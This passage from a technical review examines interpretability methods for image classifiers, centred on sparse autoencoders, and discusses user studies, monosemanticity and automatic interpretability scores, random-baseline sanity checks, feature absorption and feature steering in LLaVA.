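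Four of the concepts shown contributed to both the volleyball and basketball classes: a ball, jerseys, a person in a sports shirt, and limbs. Another concept supported only volleyball, and another only basketball. CRAFT, applied to the same picture with ResNet-50, also produced recognisable concepts, including what looked like a floor for each class. But it learned each class's concepts separately, so its explanation did not connect the two floor concepts.

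In FaCT, the connection is exact for this picture. A feature has the same activation and heatmap whichever class the analyst examines, so the evidence for "ball" in both scores comes from the same pixels. This holds even if the feature responds to something else in other pictures.

The shared concepts explain why both scores were high, but not why volleyball scored higher. The gap between the scores is exactly the sum of the differences between each concept's contributions to the two classes. But the researchers report each contribution as a percentage of the positive evidence for its class, which leaves out evidence against basketball and makes the two lists hard to compare. The names of the two class-specific concepts don't help much either, because the best labels from CLIP-Dissect, an automatic labelling method, were "volleyball" and "basketball".

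### Explaining a different model

FaCT's explanations are exact for FaCT, but most users start with a different model. An ordinary classifier must first become a B-cos network. *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) reduces the training needed for this step by converting pretrained networks instead of training new ones from scratch. The converted networks are often more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch, but conversion changes the model, and inserting the autoencoder changes it again.

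The original network and FaCT could disagree on more than 3 per cent of images, despite the small loss of accuracy. Images that go from wrong to right partly offset those that go from right to wrong, and a switch from one wrong class to another does not affect accuracy.

None of this is a problem if FaCT is the model in use, because the explanation then describes the network that makes the decisions. The added computing time is also small, at 112 seconds instead of 104 for 50,000 images in a late layer of DenseNet-121. But when someone is checking an existing classifier, the autoencoder may fail to reproduce the activation for a watermark. The watermark then disappears from both FaCT's prediction and its explanation, while the original classifier continues to rely on it. An explanation of the original model that included the reconstruction error's contribution would at least show that something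 was missing.

Splitting units by their inputs avoids this problem because the parts add up to the original activations. In *DUNE*'s tests on DINOv2, replacing the activations with a top-k autoencoder's reconstruction lowered ImageNet accuracy from 84.3 to 82.2 per cent, while using DUNE's subunits left it unchanged. The subunits also scored better than the autoencoder's features on all three measures of monosemanticity. However, DUNE does not limit how many subunits are active at once, and several may represent the same concept, so an explanation based on them could be long and repetitive.

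## Testing whether sparse autoencoder features hold one concept each

FaCT's sums are exact whether or not each feature holds one concept, so purity has to be tested separately. Researchers have tested whether people see one concept in the images that activate a feature, whether a second training run produces the same feature, and whether the network uses the feature. A feature can pass one of these tests and fail the others. For example, a feature that looks clear to people might have no effect on the output, or might disappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start.

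Most of this evidence comes from vision transformers and language models. The evidence for convolutional networks consists of FaCT's user study, a set of worked examples from InceptionV1, and a larger human comparison that used non-negative factors instead of autoencoder features.

### People judging directions in convolutional networks

CRAFT's user tests did not include single channels. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared single channels with CRAFT directions in three online experiments with 481 participants. They took 80 channels each from ResNet-50 and VGG-16. For each channel, they used CRAFT to factorise the layer's activations on the 300 images that activated the channel most into ten directions. They then kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

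Each question showed nine images that strongly activated a unit, nine that barely activated it, and two new images. Participants had to pick the new image that belonged with the first group, so guessing would succeed half the time. In the first experiment, people could sometimes answer without recognising the unit's pattern. For example, if the weakly activating images all showed monkeys, they could rule out a new image of a monkey. In the other two experiments, the researchers matched the classes of the two groups as closely as they could.

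| Experiment | Correct, channels | Correct, learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, matched classes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16, matched classes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Learned directions did better each time, but the gain was again smaller on VGG-16, where Doumanoglou and colleagues also found little improvement. This may be because the learned directions in VGG-16 lay somewhat closer to single channels. In both networks, people did better with learned directions from deeper layers, but there was no significant trend with depth for channels.

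The researchers also checked whether the networks used these directions by multiplying each unit's strength by the gradient of the output. On this measure, the directions were about as important as the channels in ResNet-50 and slightly more important in VGG-16. But they tested only one of the ten directions found for each channel, and the other nine may be less coherent.

The percentages also look better than they are, because the true baseline is above 50 per cent. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original task but replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of each unit's activation range, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants were still right 60.0 per cent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer, presumably by ruling out the wrong answer. The baseline therefore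 varies between networks. Learned directions keep their advantage if their baseline is similar to that of single units, but this control covered only single units.

### People judging autoencoder features in transformers

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* replaced the two-way choice with tasks that participants could not solve by eliminating an option. Participants saw the nine images that most strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps, and a synthetic image that activates it. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image. A click on a spot of average activation scored 50, and a click on the strongest spot scored 100. In the other task, they described the feature in a few words, and CLIP measured how well the description matched the regions that activated it.

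The study tested top-k autoencoders on six vision transformers and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Median scores for locating a feature ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for an ordinary supervised transformer. The descriptions had a median similarity of 0.25 to 0.27, on a scale where mismatched pairs averaged 0.19 and the best matches reached about 0.35. People could therefore locate and describe many of the features, but less reliably in the four foundation models, which include CLIP and DINOv2, than in the supervised model of the same size.

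These features also mattered to a prediction. The researchers trained a linear classifier on each transformer's output, drew 559 images and, for each image, kept the three features that contributed most to the classifier's decision. They left out features that were active on more than 10 per cent of patches, so the results don't cover features like FaCT's always-active concepts.

The study is a limited test of monosemanticity because it assumed that autoencoder features hold one concept each and did not compare them with single coordinates. Like FaCT's user study, it could also miss a second concept that does not appear in the images that activate a feature most strongly.

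Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features but worst at locating them, so their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. This is a reason for caution about studies, such as FaCT's, that ask people how clear a feature seems.

### The monosemanticity score

Human studies are too slow for dictionaries with tens of thousands of features, so researchers have looked for automatic scores. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) recommended checking such scores against large human experiments. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), Pach, Karthik and colleagues did this for their monosemanticity score.

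The score is the average similarity between pairs of images, in which pairs that activate the feature strongly count for more. Let $s_{nm}$ be the similarity of images n and m according to a separate vision model, usually DINOv2. Let $\tilde a^k_n$ be the activation of feature k on image n, rescaled so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. Then

$$\mathrm{MS}_k = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a^k_n\, \tilde a^k_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a^k_n\, \tilde a^k_m}$$

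Suppose three images have activations of 1, 1 and 0.5. The first two have a similarity of 0.8, and the third has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them. The pairs get weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the score is (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5. Like FaCT's C2 score, this measure compares the images that activate a unit, but it uses whole images instead of the regions that activated the unit.

In the user study, 71 people on Mechanical Turk compared 1,000 pairs of units. They saw the 16 images that activated each unit most strongly and chose the set that looked more focused on one thing. The majority of three answers agreed with the score for 82.8 per cent of pairs. Agreement was only slightly better than chance when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, and reached 100 per cent for the largest differences.

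In the last layer of CLIP ViT-L, the original coordinates had an average score of 0.0135. Autoencoder features averaged 0.12 to 0.23, depending on the autoencoder's design and dictionary size. Pach and colleagues also found improvements in three other vision transformers.

The apparent gain of tenfold or more is hard to interpret because the score is a poor measure of the original coordinates. According to the paper's appendix, their average score was 0.0135 in all five layers tested, and individual coordinates hardly differed from it. Rescaling probably explains this. A coordinate in a transformer takes both positive and negative values, so after rescaling, a typical image ends up near the middle of the range and still gets substantial weight. The score is then close to the average similarity of all images, regardless of which ones activate the coordinate most strongly. An autoencoder feature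 is zero on most images, so those images drop out of the calculation. It would be fairer to compare the images that most strongly activate each kind of unit. The user study included original coordinates, but Pach and colleagues do not report how people judged them as a group.

The comparison between different autoencoders is more reliable. It shows that allowing fewer active features raised the monosemanticity scores but made the reconstruction worse. The autoencoder explained 74.9 per cent of the variance with at most 50 active features, 66.8 per cent with 20 (the setting used for most results), and 31.3 per cent with one.

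### The automatic interpretability score

Chiaburu and colleagues instead test whether a description of a feature predicts where the feature will be active. Their automatic interpretability score adapts a method from language model research, where the description refers to words in a text. An image has no words, so they first turn it into captions.

1. They train an autoencoder on a vision transformer's patch vectors.
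2. They divide each image into a 4 by 4 grid, and LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, writes a caption for each of the 16 squares.
3. For each feature, they find the ten images that activate it most. Gemma, a language model, reads the captions of five of these images, each with the feature's activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and proposes a common concept in one sentence.
4. Gemma then reads the captions of the other five images and of five random ones. Using only the proposed concept, it predicts the activation in each square.
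5. The score is the correlation between the 160 predicted and the 160 true activations.

Gemma described one feature as green vegetation such as leaves and grass, and its predictions correlated with the true values at 0.76. When the researchers shuffled the captions at random, the average score fell to about zero, so the result depends on what the captions describe.

To test whether the score matches human judgement, they gave 21 people the same two tasks, using images in place of captions and a simpler scale from 0 to 2, and kept the answers of 16. Across 14 images, the model's success had a correlation of 0.62 with the participants', but with so few images the true value could be anywhere between 0.13 and 0.87. The study also covered only two features, tree branches and water, and people found both easy to name. It shows that people and the model tend to struggle with the same images, but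 not that the score would rank clear features above confusing ones, which is the score's main purpose.

A high score also doesn't guarantee that a feature is monosemantic. If a feature responds to cars and reptile scales, the language model could describe it as "cars or reptile scales" and predict its activations well. The score could also fail to reflect one of the concepts. In the vegetation example, a square showing blue sky and clouds had an activation of 6, as high as that of a leaf, but the description did not mention sky.

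### Scores that disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues calculated the score for three transformers (DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer), three image collections and three kinds of autoencoder. They scored up to 200 features in each of the 27 combinations. The "vanilla" autoencoder penalises the total strength of the features. The matching-pursuit version picks one feature, subtracts its contribution and repeats this up to 100 times.

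| Autoencoder | Features active per patch | Average score over nine settings | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 50% | 0.26 | 0.15–0.35 |
| Top-k | 20% | 0.08 | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.35 | 0.28–0.43 |

All 27 autoencoders reconstructed the activations well, explaining 89 to 99 per cent of the variance, so good reconstruction doesn't make features easy to describe. The researchers also calculated the monosemanticity score and several common measures of a dictionary's structure. Most of these did not correlate strongly with one another, and none correlated strongly with the automatic interpretability score, so the researchers advise against relying on any single measure.

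Their caution is reasonable, but some of the disagreement comes from how they calculated the measures. Their version of the monosemanticity score divides by the number of image pairs, where Pach and colleagues divide by the total weight. This penalises any feature that is active on few images. Take a collection of 100 images and two units, both of which have an activation of either 0 or 1:

| Unit | Score of Pach and colleagues | Version of Chiaburu and colleagues |
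|---|---|---|
| Active on 10 images with a similarity of 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.008 |
| Active on 50 images with a similarity of 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.025 |

The first unit is far more coherent, but the second version ranks it lower. Across the 27 settings, the reported monosemanticity values correlate at about −0.33 with the automatic interpretability score. The sparsest autoencoders had the lowest monosemanticity scores, as expected from this formula, so the result does not show that the original score would disagree with the automatic interpretability score.

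Two of the structural measures also distinguish poorly between dictionaries. One is the share of feature pairs that are active together on at least one image. In 23 of the 27 settings, this share was exactly 1. Chiaburu and colleagues treat a high share as a sign of polysemantic features, but two pure concepts can easily appear in the same photograph. The other measure is the largest overlap between any two directions. Each dictionary had 12,288 features, or about 75 million pairs, so a single near-duplicate pair produces a bad value.

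All these correlations also compare averages for whole dictionaries. Two scores could agree well about individual features and still rank the 27 dictionaries differently.

The top-k autoencoder was unusually dense, allowing more than 2,400 active features per patch, compared with at most 64 in the CLIP study by Dreyer and colleagues and 16 in FaCT. Each patch vector has only 384 or 768 coordinates, so with that many features, training for reconstruction does little to make any of them specialise. The poor top-k scores probably don't apply to the much sparser dictionaries in those studies.

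The most direct comparison with original coordinates used DINOv2's final layer and photographs of birds. Features of the vanilla autoencoder averaged 0.35 on the automatic interpretability score, compared with 0.28 for the coordinates. In the three earlier layers tested, most of the 200 coordinates produced no usable score, so those comparisons provide little evidence.

### Autoencoders with random parts

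A score can only show that training found real concepts if an autoencoder that learned much less scores worse. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on two language models, using ordinary autoencoders and versions in which part of the network stayed at or near its random starting values. The table shows results for one autoencoder design on a middle layer of Gemma 2. Probing tests whether a single feature can identify a concept, where chance performance is 0.5. Editing tests whether swapping feature strengths changes one fact in the model's output without changing others.

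| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder directions kept near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder weights fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also scored how well a language model's description of a feature predicted which texts would activate it. The fully trained version scored 0.90 and the second version scored 0.88, where chance is 0.5. They conclude that current scores are not enough to show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the scores rather than of autoencoders.

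The second version is less random than it sounds, because its directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, so they could turn by up to about 37 degrees. A direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. That is a close match in a space with 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The versions with parts fixed completely at random did noticeably worse at editing, and with a random encoder only about 30 per cent of features had a description score above 0.7.

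People and language models judge a feature by the inputs that activate it, which depend on the encoder, but the feature's relevance, $a_i\,(v_i^\top c)$, also depends on its decoder direction. With a trained encoder, a feature could therefore activate on a clear and consistent set of images while its decoder direction stays close to random. The feature would look monosemantic, but its relevance would mean little. Tests that delete features and measure the effect on the output, like those of Dreyer and colleagues, check for this problem better than looking at images does.

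Training may also have changed the dictionaries little in the vanilla autoencoders of Chiaburu and colleagues. For DINOv2, the largest overlap between two directions was 0.3146 on all three image collections, and for the other two transformers it was always 0.2111. Such exact agreement would be unlikely if training had changed the dictionaries much. Both values are also close to the largest overlaps expected among 12,288 random directions, roughly 0.29 and 0.20. These autoencoders nevertheless scored much higher on automatic interpretability than the top-k versions.

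For vision, Korznikov and colleagues offer only a visual comparison of trained and completely random autoencoders on four layers of CLIP. In two of the layers, some trained features showed clearer concepts. In the other two, many trained features remained ambiguous, and the difference from the random features was not always obvious.

### Whether a second run finds the same features

The same experiments suggest why repeated training can produce different features. After 5 per cent of its training, one autoencoder already explained 0.80 of the variance, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most of its directions had barely moved from their random start. Another random start would presumably lead to different directions but a similar reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues cite 2025 work by Paulo and Belrose, which found that autoencoders trained on the same data do learn different features.

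Artificial data can show whether autoencoders find the correct features. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations with 100 coordinates from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of which were active at a time. They gave four autoencoder designs the correct number of features and level of sparsity. When all the true features were equally common, the top-k design recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance.

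When some features were much rarer than others, as seems to be true in real networks, top-k recovered 43 per cent of them and the others 7 to 9 per cent. Almost all the features they found were common. That is a concern for anyone looking for spurious cues, since a watermark on a few training photographs is a rare feature. The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those in real images.

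Features that change between runs can still be coherent. One run might divide dogs by breed and another by body part, and people could find every feature in both runs easy to name. But an analyst couldn't treat either set of features as the network's own concepts. Colin and colleagues chose non-negative factorisation for their experiments on convolutional networks partly because they consider it more stable than an autoencoder.

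### Features that split or absorb one another

Sparse autoencoders are trained to use few features, which can distort general concepts. Suppose every dog adds (1, 0) to the activation in a two-channel layer, and terriers add a further (0, 1), so a terrier has the activation (1, 1). A dictionary with the features "dog" and "terrier" needs both to represent a terrier, each with a strength of 1. A single feature along (0.71, 0.71) could represent it alone, with a strength of 1.41. This second solution is sparser and equally exact, but the "dog" feature does not activate on terriers. An explanation of a terrier would therefore give no relevance to "dog", and someone looking only at the images that activate the "dog" feature would not notice the problem.

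Researchers call this absorption because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one. In the related problem of splitting, one concept turns into several narrower features. Both affect a feature's completeness more than its purity, so the scores described above are unlikely to detect them.

Gorton found a possible example in InceptionV1 of a feature that has lost part of its concept. One channel in the layer mixed3b responds to edges between an object and its background, with a preference for fur on one side. The sparse autoencoder replaced this channel with two features, one for edges in general and another for fur edges at the same angle. The general feature has lost part of its concept if it does not activate on fur edges, but Gorton did not test this.

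The same layer also has a channel that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder divided it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger sparsity penalty. The mixed feature became weaker and the two pure ones stronger. A stronger penalty helped here but would do harm in the terrier example, so no single setting is likely to suit every concept.

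Gorton's examples come from the network's early layers and are not a systematic test. Their advantage over most studies is that Gorton looked at images from across each feature's range of activation, not only those that activated it most strongly. Bozoukov suggests automatic scoring as a next step.

Matryoshka autoencoders are one attempt to protect general concepts. They arrange features in nested groups and train the smallest group to reconstruct the activation as well as it can on its own, which encourages it to learn broad concepts. Pach and colleagues trained one on photographs of plants and animals and used the biological family tree to measure how specific each feature was. Features in later groups tended to be more specific, though the first two groups were in the wrong order. However, when Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data in which some features were rarer than others,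 this design was among the three that recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features.

### Concepts that vary continuously

Some concepts don't divide naturally into a fixed number of features. Different curve detectors in InceptionV1 respond to curves at different angles, and earlier researchers had found channels for some angles but not others. Gorton tested the autoencoder's features on artificial curves of many angles and sizes, and found new detectors for several of the missing angles.

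This was an improvement over the channels, but a curve can face any direction, so a dictionary could cover the full circle with eight broad detectors or forty narrow ones, and neither number would be more correct. A curve that falls between two detectors may activate both, which would split its relevance between features that a person would describe in almost the same words.

Chiaburu and colleagues cite Bhalla and colleagues, who argue for studying such families, known as concept manifolds, instead of individual directions. One option for an explanation is to add up the relevance of the whole family and report the angle separately. The subspaces of Chormai and colleagues could in principle hold such a family, though their method cannot distinguish a continuous family from a mixture of unrelated concepts.

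### Changing a feature and watching the output

To show that a model uses a feature, researchers have to show that the feature affects the output. Pach and colleagues tested for such effects in LLaVA, whose language model receives images through CLIP. They inserted an autoencoder between CLIP and the language model and changed the strength of one feature at a time. Strengthening a feature for pencils, for instance, gradually turned a love poem into a poem about pencils.

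Across 100 features and ten requests, changing a feature produced output that included the intended concept and still followed the request in 42.4 per cent of cases. The figure was 35.8 per cent for the difference between average activations with and without the concept, which is similar to the carrying directions of Pahde and colleagues. When the goal was to remove a concept and leave unrelated content intact, the features succeeded in 52.5 per cent of cases and the difference in averages in 33.3 per cent. Many features can therefore influence the output when someone changes them directly, but these results do not measure how much the model relies on the same features when it processes an ordinary image.

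A feature whose images show one narrow concept can also have a broader effect on the language model's output. For example, a feature for golden retrievers could make LLaVA mention dogs of any kind. Some other features had no clear effect. Pach and colleagues suggest that the language model may not distinguish concepts as finely as the autoencoder does.
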